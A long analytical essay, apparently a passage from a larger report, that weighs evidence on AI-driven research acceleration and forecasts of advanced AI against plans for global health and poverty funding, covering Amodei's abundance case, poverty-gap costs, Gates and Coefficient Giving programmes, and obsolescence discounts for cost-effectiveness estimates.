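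In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares benchmarks with ordinary work inside AI companies. Naam calculates that models reach 80% success on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from benchmarks are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. METR times its tasks using generally skilled programmers, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Naam thinks this may explain some of the gap but not all of it, and that the gap is growing.

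His figure for OpenAI is compatible with the company's own, though it sounds far worse. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The same agents can finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks and still be unreliable on tasks longer than fifteen minutes. Such an agent is very useful to a programmer who can check the result and try again, but much less useful to a health service that has to trust the first answer.

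### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its research speed. METR's researchers examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their results on 5 November. They found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

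According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 or 1.8 times, so METR's central estimate is closer to Anthropic's September finding than the news reports suggest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the documentation for an Anthropic model released that month already gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times. He takes the new result as a sign that AI could be improving itself without human help (recursive self-improvement, or RSI) in less than a year.

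The result is important, but outsiders can't check it. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the details would help others go faster. He also said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but that the models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

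METR has doubts about the number because the index covers work that is easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the company's progress since August 2025 as 16.4 index points a year, about 17% faster than the 14 that the research group Epoch AI measures for the field since late 2024. OpenAI's researchers also credited people with most of the key ideas behind its recent models.

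METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident. The evidence supports the first step of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, since AI now seems to make at least one company's research considerably faster. But a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort across science to double every year, and most sciences can't run their experiments on computers as an AI company can.

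### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

Forecasters have looked at much of this evidence and still disagree by decades. In 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published a scenario named AI 2027. Naam says that in the scenario's fast version, AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. The group has since updated its forecasts. When MacAskill and Moorhouse checked the prediction website Metaculus in February 2025, forecasters there expected the first general AI system in mid-2030. By July 2026, they expected it in October 2032.

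The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and reported a median date of 2050 for AGI. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

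The forecasts are therefore about different events. AI could write nearly all software in 2029 and still be worse than a good judge or psychotherapist in 2045, in which case both groups would be roughly right. Different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, because the AI Futures scenario assumes that automated coding soon leads to the automation of much else. The November results on judgement are a reason to doubt that step, but Cotra's experience in 2026 suggests not putting much trust in cautious forecasts about coding.

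### A ten-year plan

A charity might want to build a teacher-training college in a poor country. Construction would take three years, the first teachers would graduate in year six, and most of the benefit would come after year ten, when their pupils start to earn.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the plan is sound. Good AI tutors may exist by 2030, but the schools will still need electricity, the ministry will have to approve the lessons, and parents will have to trust the tutors. The charity can try AI tools as they get cheaper and revise its curriculum every few years. The main danger is that the charity delays the college to wait for a technology that doesn't reach its villages until the 2040s.

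In MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, technology advances ten times faster while people still think and meet at their old speed. They compare this to a century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A board that reviewed its strategy every three years would face thirty years of technical change between reviews. The jobs the college prepares pupils for might disappear before those pupils left school. The charity would do better to train existing teachers now, rent instead of build, and keep some money uncommitted.

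The evidence up to November 2026 fits a mixture of the two views better than either alone. On the mixed view, AI improves very fast at work that computers can check but spreads much more slowly through everything else, so the charity should expect excellent teaching software long before most of its schools can use it. It might still train teachers, but teach them to work with such software, and put off deciding on a permanent building until it has seen a few schools try the software. The number of schools and ministries using AI in its own country would tell it more about the pace of change than METR's chart. Waiting two years for that information would mean paying some rent and starting later, whereas building a college for jobs that no longer exist would waste most of the budget.

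## Would aligned superintelligence end poverty and disease by default?

An aligned superintelligence might cure malaria and make everyone rich whether or not anyone funds bednets or schools. Poor people might then no longer need charities, though charities that revise their plans for AI still assume they will. In that case, the best thing a donor could do for the poor would be to help AI reach that point safely.

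Dario Amodei (2024) makes an unusually full case for this kind of abundance in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, a former biologist, runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in people believing in AI's benefits. He still carefully separates what he expects from what he hopes for.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, on separate tasks or together. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In biology, he expects the copies to do nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and directing the robots or people who carry them out.

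He argues that biology depends on a few very general tools, such as gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. Biologists make perhaps one such discovery a year, and he credits these discoveries with more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a shortage of ingenuity limits their number, because the same few researchers tend to make them, often years later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

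Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would compress 50–100 years of progress into 5–10. He doubts that it could fit a century into one year, because experiments would still take time. If he is right, doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases. But the same few people may keep making discoveries partly because they have the best laboratories and the easiest access to funding. If so, more ingenuity would help less than he thinks.

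He is less confident about poor countries. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest of them within 5–10 years. For incomes, he describes "a dream scenario, not what happens by default", in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, and the World Bank expects the world economy to grow by 2.5% in 2026, according to Xinhua's *World Bank lowers 2026 global growth forecast to 2.5 pct* (2026). Ten years of 20% growth would raise income per person in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to $12,400, a sixth of the present American level, if the region's population stayed the same.

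### From a cure to a patient

To end a disease, somebody has to invent a cure, a regulator has to approve it, and a factory has to make it. Then somebody has to pay for it, health workers have to deliver it, and patients have to use it. If each of these six steps lost the same share of the benefit, about 89% would have to survive each step to reach Amodei's figure of one half. He writes that drugs generally reach patients once they are developed, but admits that many existing treatments still haven't reached everyone.

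AI helps most with invention, but companies may not invent what poor people need. Neglected tropical diseases cause roughly 12% of the world's disease burden and receive less than 1% of research spending, according to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026). The report predicts that AI drug discovery will keep focusing on diseases whose patients can pay unless someone changes the incentives. This objection is weaker for superintelligence than for today's AI. If expert thinking became almost free, a small charity could afford a research programme on river blindness, although it would still have to pay for laboratories and trials.

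Amodei argues that the trials needed for approval take so long mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months, though he thinks two months would have been enough. A drug that cured nearly everyone who took it might well be approved as quickly, provided that poor countries had somewhere to test it. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals covers this gap, among others.

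Delivery looks harder. Stake and Mateen (2024) draw on experience of health programmes in Africa and Asia to reply to Amodei in *GenAI for global health*, an opinion piece sponsored by Stake's employer, Medtronic LABS. They report that fewer than half of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity and that only 37% of people there use the internet. Their colleagues train rural health workers who have never used a smartphone. Stake and Mateen also see reasons for hope, because developers are building small AI models that run on a phone without a data centre, and because countries with few old systems or rules can sometimes adopt new ones faster.

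These obstacles matter more for an AI diagnostic tool than for a vaccine, and AI could help scientists look for cures that are easy to deliver. Amodei's examples are a malaria vaccine that people need only once and mosquitoes carrying a bacterium that stops them from spreading disease. Releasing the mosquitoes takes a few central decisions at most, whereas a drug has to reach patients every time they fall ill. This argument is probably the best reply to people who think clinics will always be the bottleneck.

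Some people will refuse treatment. Amodei worries about this but suspects the problem will fade, because most people eventually adopt new health technologies. Rethink Priorities is less hopeful about farming, where mistrust and fear of risk have for decades kept farmers from taking expert advice.

### Geography, institutions and trade

A country could eliminate malaria and still stay poor. Rethink Priorities uses three traditions in development economics to ask what holds poor countries back and whether AI would help. Its analysis doesn't focus on superintelligence, so the conclusions may be too pessimistic for a world that has it. But most of the arguments about politics and trade would still apply as long as people run governments and own companies.

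AI looks most helpful with the disadvantages of geography. Tropical countries lose output to disease, heat and poor soils. Their income per person was roughly 70% of that in temperate countries in 1820, but only 25% in 1992. AI could speed up drug discovery, the breeding of drought-tolerant crops, and weather forecasting in the tropics. Rethink Priorities found earlier that weather forecasts sent by text message raised yields by up to 66% in sub-Saharan Africa.

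Its example of how such benefits can fall short is M-Pesa, the mobile money service that spread through East Africa. Access to M-Pesa reduced poverty and helped families keep up their spending after setbacks. The evidence that mobile money made whole economies more productive is much weaker, since most people used it to make payments and few to build up capital. M-Pesa was a success for a donor who wants people to suffer less, but people who receive a useful service still depend on its provider, while a country whose productivity keeps rising can pay for its own services. An AI-designed vaccine might do more for growth than M-Pesa did, because healthier people can work and study more, and Amodei expects this effect.

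Rethink Priorities thinks AI could either strengthen or weaken government institutions. An honest government could use AI to find tax fraud and check procurement contracts. A repressive one could use it to watch and censor its citizens, which would become cheaper relative to winning their support through schools and clinics. Rulers have often invested in schools and roads partly because they needed productive workers, and Rethink Priorities fears they will invest less if machines can do the work. Minerals for AI hardware may enrich the same rulers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo dominates the cobalt supply but is still among the poorest countries in the world.

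Amodei largely agrees about politics. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy and peace in the way he thinks it will favour health.

The damage to trade could hurt growth the most. Countries have most reliably become rich by moving workers from farms into factories that export. They start with cheap labour and learn to make more valuable things, and their factories have tended to catch up with those of rich countries even where institutions were weak. If robots in Ohio can make shirts as cheaply as workers in Ethiopia, companies have less reason to build factories in Ethiopia. AI also threatens call centres, data entry and basic coding, which some economists had hoped would replace manufacturing as a way to catch up. Rethink Priorities cites Acemoglu's idea of "so-so automation", good enough to displace workers but not productive enough to create new work for them.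 It also points out that the factory route was already narrowing before AI, as people leaving farms in many countries ended up in informal services.

Today's poorest people have less to lose directly from AI taking jobs. The World Bank's *How has the profile of extreme poverty changed over the last decade?* describes them as increasingly rural, younger and concentrated in Africa's poorest regions. AI can't take the job of a farmer who eats what she grows, but it might remove the factory job her daughter would have moved to the city for.

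Rethink Priorities concludes that the optimistic case depends on three assumptions: geography is the main obstacle to development, AI doesn't seriously damage institutions, and manufacturing either survives as a route to growth or has a credible replacement. It doubts all three, so it wants development funders to take up subjects they usually leave to others, including trade and industrial policy, mining, patents and access to AI, and the ability of low- and middle-income countries to regulate AI companies. It suggests that economists model how AI could change world trade. It also wants development and AI policy experts to study whether a government's access to the best models could depend on how it promises to use them.

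Its advice about AI tools is more conventional. It recommends that funders pay for the infrastructure and training that make a tool usable, and ask for as much evidence as they would for any other programme. They should back AI for tax offices or procurement only where politicians have shown they want to use it properly. In its view, traditional health programmes remain worthwhile.

The three conditions are stricter than necessary if the aim is only to end extreme poverty, because rich countries could send money to people whose economies never catch up.

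### A small share of a much larger economy

An optimist can argue that a superintelligent economy would be so large that a tiny share of its output would be enough to end poverty. The simplest measure of the amount needed is the poverty gap, the total it would take each year to bring everyone below the poverty line exactly up to it. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates the gap at 0.08% of world output in 2023, or about $86 billion, using a line of $2.15 a day at 2017 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living. If world output rose tenfold and the incomes of the poor stayed the same, the gap would be 0.008% of output.

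No government could spend the money that precisely. Household surveys typically cover between 0.001% and 0.01% of a country's population, so officials don't know how much most families consume. If payments depended on the answers, families would have a reason to understate what they have. The study behind the estimate therefore used surveys from 34 countries, home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people, to work out payments from facts that officials can check, such as what a house is made of. Reducing extreme poverty to 1% of the population in each country would cost $211 billion a year, four times as much as with perfect information. The estimate for the whole world is $304 billion.

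| What the money would do | Cost per year | Share of world output in 2023 | Share after a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the gap at $2.15 a day with perfect information | $86 billion | 0.08% | 0.008% |
| Cut poverty at $2.15 a day to 1% with workable transfers | $304 billion | 0.28% | 0.028% |
| Cut poverty at $3.00 a day to 1% with workable transfers | about $500 billion | about 0.46% | about 0.046% |

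The bottom row is a rougher estimate than the others. It uses the World Bank's current poverty line of $3.00 a day at 2021 prices, which raised the cost by 64% in the 34 countries, and assumes the same increase everywhere. AI could also make transfers cheaper by better predicting who is poor. In Togo, adding satellite images to the survey data reduced the cost by 6%.

Someone living on just over $3.00 a day is still very poor. The World Bank's *Poverty and Inequality Update* (2025) reports that 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day. Paying each of them the full $8.30 a day would cost about $11 trillion a year at American prices. Even this figure, which considerably overstates the need because it ignores the income they already have, is only about a tenth of today's world output, and would be about 1% if output rose tenfold.

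Output would take about 93 years to rise tenfold at 2.5% annual growth, 24 years at 10%, and just under 13 at 20%. Even if the whole world grew at 20%, the rate for developing countries in Amodei's dream scenario, this kind of abundance would take more than a decade to arrive.

### Why hasn't today's wealth closed the gap?

The world can already afford $304 billion a year, and ending extreme poverty has looked affordable for a long time. In 2005 the UN Millennium Project calculated that rich countries could meet its goals, which included halving extreme poverty, by raising aid from 0.25% of their national income in 2003 to 0.54% in 2015.

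Extreme poverty fell from around 2.3 billion people in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*. But this happened largely because economies grew, especially in East and South Asia, as the World Bank's *Extreme poverty* explains, and progress is now slowing. Aid grants aimed at reducing poverty fell by 8.7% between 2023 and 2024, back to their 2015 level, according to the UN Statistics Division's *No poverty*. Needs that would take much smaller sums also go unfunded. Stake and Mateen cite a World Bank estimate that reliable power for sub-Saharan Africa's health facilities would take nearly $5 billion of investment, about 0.005% of one year's world output.

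A tenfold rise in output doesn't remove several obstacles to ending poverty. Voters in rich countries mostly want their governments to spend money at home. Transfer programmes in poorer countries often pay too little to lift many families above the poverty line. The cost estimates cover only what is technically possible, and a government that neglects a region or ethnic group may not want the money to go there.

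A better version of the optimists' argument doesn't require anyone to become more generous. The $304 billion is 0.47% of the output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If their output rose tenfold, the same sum would be 0.047%, less than a fifth of the share they gave in aid in 2003. They could then nearly end extreme poverty by giving the same share as in 2003 and sending a fifth of it to poor families as well-targeted cash.

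Very fast growth would therefore quite likely end most extreme poverty eventually, if aid keeps pace with output and recipient governments let it reach poor people. The recent aid cuts are a reason to doubt that it will keep pace. Even if it does, a transfer that begins in 2045 won't help a child who would die of malaria next year, so the argument gives donors little reason to stop buying bed nets.

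### Who would own the machines?

Rich countries' willingness to give may also depend on what happens to their own workers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei still suggests growth of 10–20% a year may be possible, but he writes far more about the people who would lose from it. He predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and expects it will eventually be able to do everything. Politicians with millions of unemployed citizens may well spend the gains on them first.

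Economists often argue that comparative advantage will keep people employed, because even if AI is better at everything, it is still efficient for people to do the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Amodei thinks this argument fails if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, because the small costs of dealing with people could outweigh what they contribute. People might also find work but earn very little, since an employer has little reason to pay a person more than a dollar an hour if a machine can do the job for that.

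Most income would then go to whoever owns the machines and the companies that run them, and poor countries own very little of either. According to Rethink Priorities, the United States and China have over 90% of the computing capacity for the most advanced AI. Poor countries would benefit from cheaper imports only if they had something to sell in exchange, and labour is what most of their people have to sell. Amodei himself worries that Silicon Valley's economy could run at its own speed and leave the rest of the world behind.

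Amodei's main remedies are progressive taxation, perhaps of AI companies in particular, and philanthropy. An American tax would help a laid-off call-centre worker in Nairobi only if American voters chose to send her some of the money. Philanthropists can give abroad without a vote, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. But pledges from one company are no guarantee, and Amodei complains that many wealthy people in technology have become cynical about giving.

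Donors could also transfer wealth rather than income. Amodei imagines AI companies and the businesses around them being worth about $30 trillion. At a 5% return, a fund that owned a fifth of their shares would earn $300 billion a year, nearly the annual cost of the transfers in the table's middle row. The poor would then share in the growth of the AI economy without depending on a new aid budget each year. But the current owners would first have to give up $6 trillion of shares, and aligned AI would help them give the shares away or keep them, whichever they chose.

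## How should global health and development work change?

Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, and health funders have to spend this year's budgets before anyone knows how AI will turn out. They have changed their programmes less than AI forecasts might suggest. Coefficient Giving is paying a few people to prepare for a world transformed by AI, and the Gates Foundation is spending heavily on AI tools, but the largest new sums are going to programmes similar to those of 2015, such as bednets.

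### Preparing for four possible futures

Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, the call for proposals that closed on 21 August 2026, sketches four futures, which could overlap:

- Compressed biomedicine: AI delivers decades of biological progress in a few years. The hard part becomes approving the new treatments and getting them to poor people.
- Uneven research: AI speeds up drug design far more than the steps that follow it.
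- Explosive growth: ending poverty becomes technically possible. What is missing is political support for more aid, and a plan for raising it as the gains arrive.
- A missing rung on the development ladder: factories return to rich countries, foreign investment falls and AI takes over outsourced services. Countries with many young people then have too few jobs for them and collect less tax.

The funder gives no probabilities for these scenarios and doesn't expect applicants to determine which one will happen. But some preparations take so long that they have to start early. Its examples are clinical trial sites in LMICs, regulators able to approve drugs quickly, and health data on populations that existing datasets underrepresent. A malaria drug has to be tested among people who get malaria, so faster lab work in Boston doesn't help much if nobody has trained trial staff in Malawi. These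 investments are also fairly low-risk, since they would get ordinary drugs to patients sooner even if AI achieves less than expected.

Exploratory grants (under $100,000) could pay for a report on which stages of drug development would hold up the rest. Standard grants (up to $1 million) could fund a quarterly survey of how AI is affecting incomes in call centres and software outsourcing, or a study of how to tax an economy in which wages are shrinking. Major grants ($1–10 million) could place a team inside a government to redesign cash transfers, or start an organisation that uses mobile-money and satellite data to run cheaper, faster randomised trials. Most grants would last up to two years. Three $10 million grants would use up the whole budget, even at the top of its $10–30 million range, so it can pay for plans and small teams but probably not for trial sites in a dozen countries.

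Coefficient Giving still requires answers to its usual questions about benefits and costs, and says it is very unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact, such as a specific decision it would inform. These requirements are sensible, but a tax study can't meet them the way a bednet campaign can, because the size of the study's benefit depends on how the future turns out. The funder seems aware of this problem, since one of its suggested projects is research on how cost-effectiveness estimates should change if transformative AI is coming, perhaps by giving health a different weight relative to income.

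By the end of November 2026 it had apparently not announced any grants from the call. It had warned applicants that larger grants would take longer to review.

### AI tools for clinics and farms

The call excludes projects that use AI directly as a tool for health, schooling or farming, which Coefficient Giving funds through its regular grants. The Gates Foundation has centred its response to AI on such tools, and in September 2026 it committed at least $1 billion over two years. According to Hindustan Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI*, 40% will go to education (some of it in American classrooms), 40% to health care, 10% to agriculture and 10% to digital foundations such as language data.

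Bill Gates argues that companies left to the market will build the best tools first for the people most able to pay. For example, speech recognition tools have a failure rate below 6% in English and over ten times that in Yoruba, a major West African language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access* (2026). The Gates Foundation has therefore gathered 60 partners, including the largest AI companies, to collect better language data. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, says in the Associated Press' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that the work would be worth doing "even if AI was frozen right now".

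The plan makes sense even to someone who rejects every forecast of transformative AI. Gates himself expects AI to bring far more than better tools. He has called the coming transition one of the most turbulent times in human history and supports slowing AI down. But the foundation has not reserved any of the four shares for dealing with the lost jobs and shrinking tax revenue that worry Coefficient Giving.

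In health, the Gates Foundation is focusing mainly on delivering care, which Gates thinks matters even more than drug discovery. Observer's *Bill Gates and OpenAI Join Forces to Launch A.I. Health Program* (2026) describes Horizon1000, a $50 million project with OpenAI that aims to reach 1,000 primary care clinics in two years, or about $50,000 per clinic. It starts in Rwanda, which has one health worker per 1,000 people, and will help staff with patient intake, triage and referrals.

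There is still little evidence on whether AI tools for frontline health workers improve patients' health. *$60 Million to Evaluate AI Decision Support Tools for Frontline Health Workers* (Vota, 2026) reports that only four of the 86 randomised trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023 took place in low- and middle-income countries. The Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation are funding evaluations to fill this gap. The larger evaluations take one to two years, and the AI company may well have replaced the model being tested by then.

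The foundation's partners also have commercial interests. Anthropic is making part of its contribution to a four-year, $200 million partnership in credits for its own model. Observer's *Bill Gates Is Spending $1 Billion* (2026) points out that such deals give a few companies early influence over which tools, datasets and standards become established.

Most charitable AI projects remain disconnected pilots, and the AI Access Initiative is trying to bring some into wide use. It grew out of Evidence Action, a nonprofit whose cheap health programmes have reached more than 500 million people. *Why AI for good still isn't scaling* (Cheney, 2025) reports that Kanika Bahl stopped running Evidence Action to lead the initiative, which the charity planned to turn into a separate organisation. Bahl wants to find the few projects that are cheap and effective enough to reach the 3.5 billion people living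 in poverty. An earlier Evidence Action project had assessed more than 30 uses of AI for this purpose.

The standards that made Evidence Action popular with effective altruists could be very useful here, but the initiative has close ties to the industry it will judge. Amodei and a senior Google executive advised the earlier project, and Evidence Action lists Bahl as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. If the initiative found that a clinic would benefit more from a nurse than from a chatbot, that would be a good sign of its independence.

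### More money for familiar programmes

GiveWell is growing very quickly. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) attributes the growth to a larger and more experienced research team, bigger grants, gaps left by cuts in foreign aid, and a lower bar for funding. A programme now needs an estimated cost-effectiveness of six times GiveWell's benchmark, down from eight. The explanation doesn't mention AI changing which programmes are worth funding. GiveWell does use AI to catch errors in its cost-effectiveness models, but has had less success using it to find weaknesses in its research.

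On 30 November, Coefficient Giving and its main donors committed a further $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, including $2 billion for malaria. This brings the 2026–2028 total to $4.5 billion, and the call on transformative AI is less than 1% of that. Even the $165 million fund that Coefficient Giving (2026) launched in September to help countries cope with falling aid is at least five times as large as the call.

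AI does influence these decisions by changing how much money is available. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, expects many more donors soon, some of whom will presumably have made their fortunes in AI. He argues for spending now, because the cheapest ways of saving lives still lack funding and charities need time to grow. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that the expected money depends on "extremely volatile assets" and on how much their owners give away.

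Coefficient Giving has also promised the Against Malaria Foundation any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies, partly to keep its own AI policy work independent. In *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the foundation warns that the gift won't produce cash for some time.

*New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions* proposes using new AI fortunes to give $2.5 billion a year directly to the health budgets of six to ten poor countries with committed governments. Another $50 million a year would help up to 30 countries build institutions that decide which treatments to pay for. The blog post, published by the Center for Global Development, a think tank that takes no institutional positions, argues that money tied to one disease or method can't move when something better appears.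 For example, a donor might earmark everything for malaria vaccines just as gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a mosquito population) become more cost-effective.

That argument becomes much stronger if AI is about to produce many new treatments. AI could also help the institutions, because they lack analysts. India's agency, for example, completed only 30 assessments in four years.

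The cost estimate is less convincing. The post estimates that the $2.5 billion would avert about 12.5 million DALYs (years of healthy life lost to illness or early death) and claims that this figure allows for some diminishing returns. But at the post's median cost of $200 per DALY, $2.5 billion would avert exactly 12.5 million with no such allowance. The post's author concedes that bednets are cheaper per DALY, and discloses having managed the network on which the $50 million programme is modelled.

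The Center for Global Development's *AI for Global Development* predicts that some uses of AI will bring incremental gains and a few will reshape whole economies.

### The obsolescence discount

A funder who wants to include AI in an ordinary cost-effectiveness estimate can use an obsolescence discount, a yearly reduction in a programme's expected benefit for the chance that AI has made the programme irrelevant by then. If that chance is *h* each year, a benefit *t* years away keeps this share of its value:

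(1 − *h*)^*t*

If *h* is 10%, a death averted this year keeps nearly all its value, because *t* is close to zero. A benefit ten years away keeps 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its value.

Deworming does much worse. Charities give children cheap pills against intestinal worms, partly in the hope that they will earn more as adults. If the extra earnings start in year 10 and stay the same for 40 years, the average share that survives is

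(0.9¹⁰ + 0.9¹¹ + … + 0.9⁴⁹) ÷ 40 ≈ 8.6%

GiveWell already discounts future income by 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for the possibility that some upheaval changes the world. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* tentatively recommended keeping the 1.4%, which was roughly in line with other estimates. A 2022 forum post, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, argues that 1.4% is far too low. It starts from Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2040, then 18 years away. If the yearly chance is constant, it must be 3.8%, since 0.962¹⁸ is about one half.

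The table applies several values of *h* to a net that protects people for three years and to the deworming example, with no other discounting. The second row uses the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, whose answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

| Yearly chance *h* | Basis | Share kept by a net bought now | Share kept by later earnings from deworming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | GiveWell's allowance for all upheavals | 99% | 67% |
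| 2.1% | Expert survey on AGI, 2026 | 98% | 55% |
| 3.8% | Even odds of transformative AI within 18 years | 96% | 35% |
| 10% | Illustration | 90% | 8.6% |

The value of a net hardly depends on which forecaster is right, while the value of deworming depends on it almost entirely.

*GiveWell misuses discount rates* notes that GiveWell discounts future income but not deaths averted. Most of its top charities are on the list mainly because they save lives, so a higher rate would change less than one might expect. GiveWell has said that it wouldn't expect even a 10% rate to alter the list. It has already dropped deworming from the list for another reason. According to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, GiveWell still thought the pills were highly cost-effective, with a small chance of large income gains, but found the evidence too uncertain.

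### What the formula leaves out

The formula understates a programme's value in many cases because it assumes that a benefit falls to zero once AI makes the programme irrelevant. A woman who earns more because she was healthy as a child may still benefit from the extra income in a richer economy, though each extra dollar will probably matter less to her. If the earnings gain kept half its value after the transition, the deworming programme would keep 54% of its total value at *h* = 10%.

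AI may also reach her long after it is built. A commenter on *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people*, a forum discussion of AI and global health, argues that a funder should ask when AI will change the lives of the people a programme serves. If the discount began only after a ten-year lag, the earnings would keep 25% of their value instead of 8.6%. AI may never reach some people, and AI that enriches California but not rural Kenya doesn't make a Kenyan programme obsolete. A funder who thinks transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and a 50% chance of making the programme pointless if it does, should use an *h* of about 5%, which leaves 26%.

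Saving lives might become more valuable. One reply to the 2022 post argues that people saved now could live longer and better if medicine advances quickly, so only the risk of extinction or a global catastrophe should reduce the value of saving them. Suppose a child would otherwise live another 60 years, and there is a 30% chance that AI-designed medicine adds 30 more. Saving her then gives her an expected 69 years instead of 60, which is 15% more. The 30% is invented, but the example shows why lives and earnings shouldn't be discounted at the same rate.

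Nobody knows *h*, and it is unlikely to stay constant. A rate of 10% implies a slightly more than 50% chance of obsolescence within seven years, which is plausible only if AGI arrives about when Metaculus forecasters expect it and transforms poor countries almost immediately. The 2022 post recommends replacing the constant rate with a separate probability for each year. A reader of *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* suggested that AI might cut the expected value of other work by 50–90%. Rethink Priorities replied that no single percentage would be adequate, because AI could also make some problems worse, and work on them more valuable.

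A donor who saves her money until better tools arrive can't use it to help people who die in the meantime. At the 2024 rate, malaria would kill about 3.7 million people during a six-year wait for a vaccine in 2033. ScienceMon (2025), a biologist, argues in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* that he has reason to donate now because he won't be around to help anyone in 2040 if superintelligence goes horribly, and nobody will need his help that badly if it goes wonderfully.

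His argument is weaker for the outcomes in between. AI might produce cheap cures that poor countries still can't afford to deliver, and a donor with savings could then do a great deal of good. That is a reason to keep some money in reserve, but hardly a reason to put off buying bed nets, which cost a few dollars each and help prevent children from dying of malaria.

### Which programmes gain and which lose

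The prospect of advanced AI hardly changes the case for funding bednets, vaccination campaigns, contraceptives and cash for families who are hungry now. Their benefits arrive within a few years, before AI is likely to make much difference to the people who receive them. Funders who expect AGI in 2032 should therefore spend this part of their budgets in much the same way as those who expect it in 2050.

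Trial sites, drug regulators and health data become more valuable because faster discovery increases the need for them. So do payment systems and digital identification, which a government would need if it suddenly had much more money to distribute. Timing matters a lot for all of these. If there is a 10% chance each year that AI starts producing drugs faster than poor countries can test them, a trial network that takes five years to build has a 41% chance of being ready too late. Funding that a health ministry can redirect also becomes more valuable, provided the ministry is competent and wants to help the people who need it. Among AI projects, recordings of spoken Yoruba should remain useful to later models, whereas software built closely around a 2026 model may not last.

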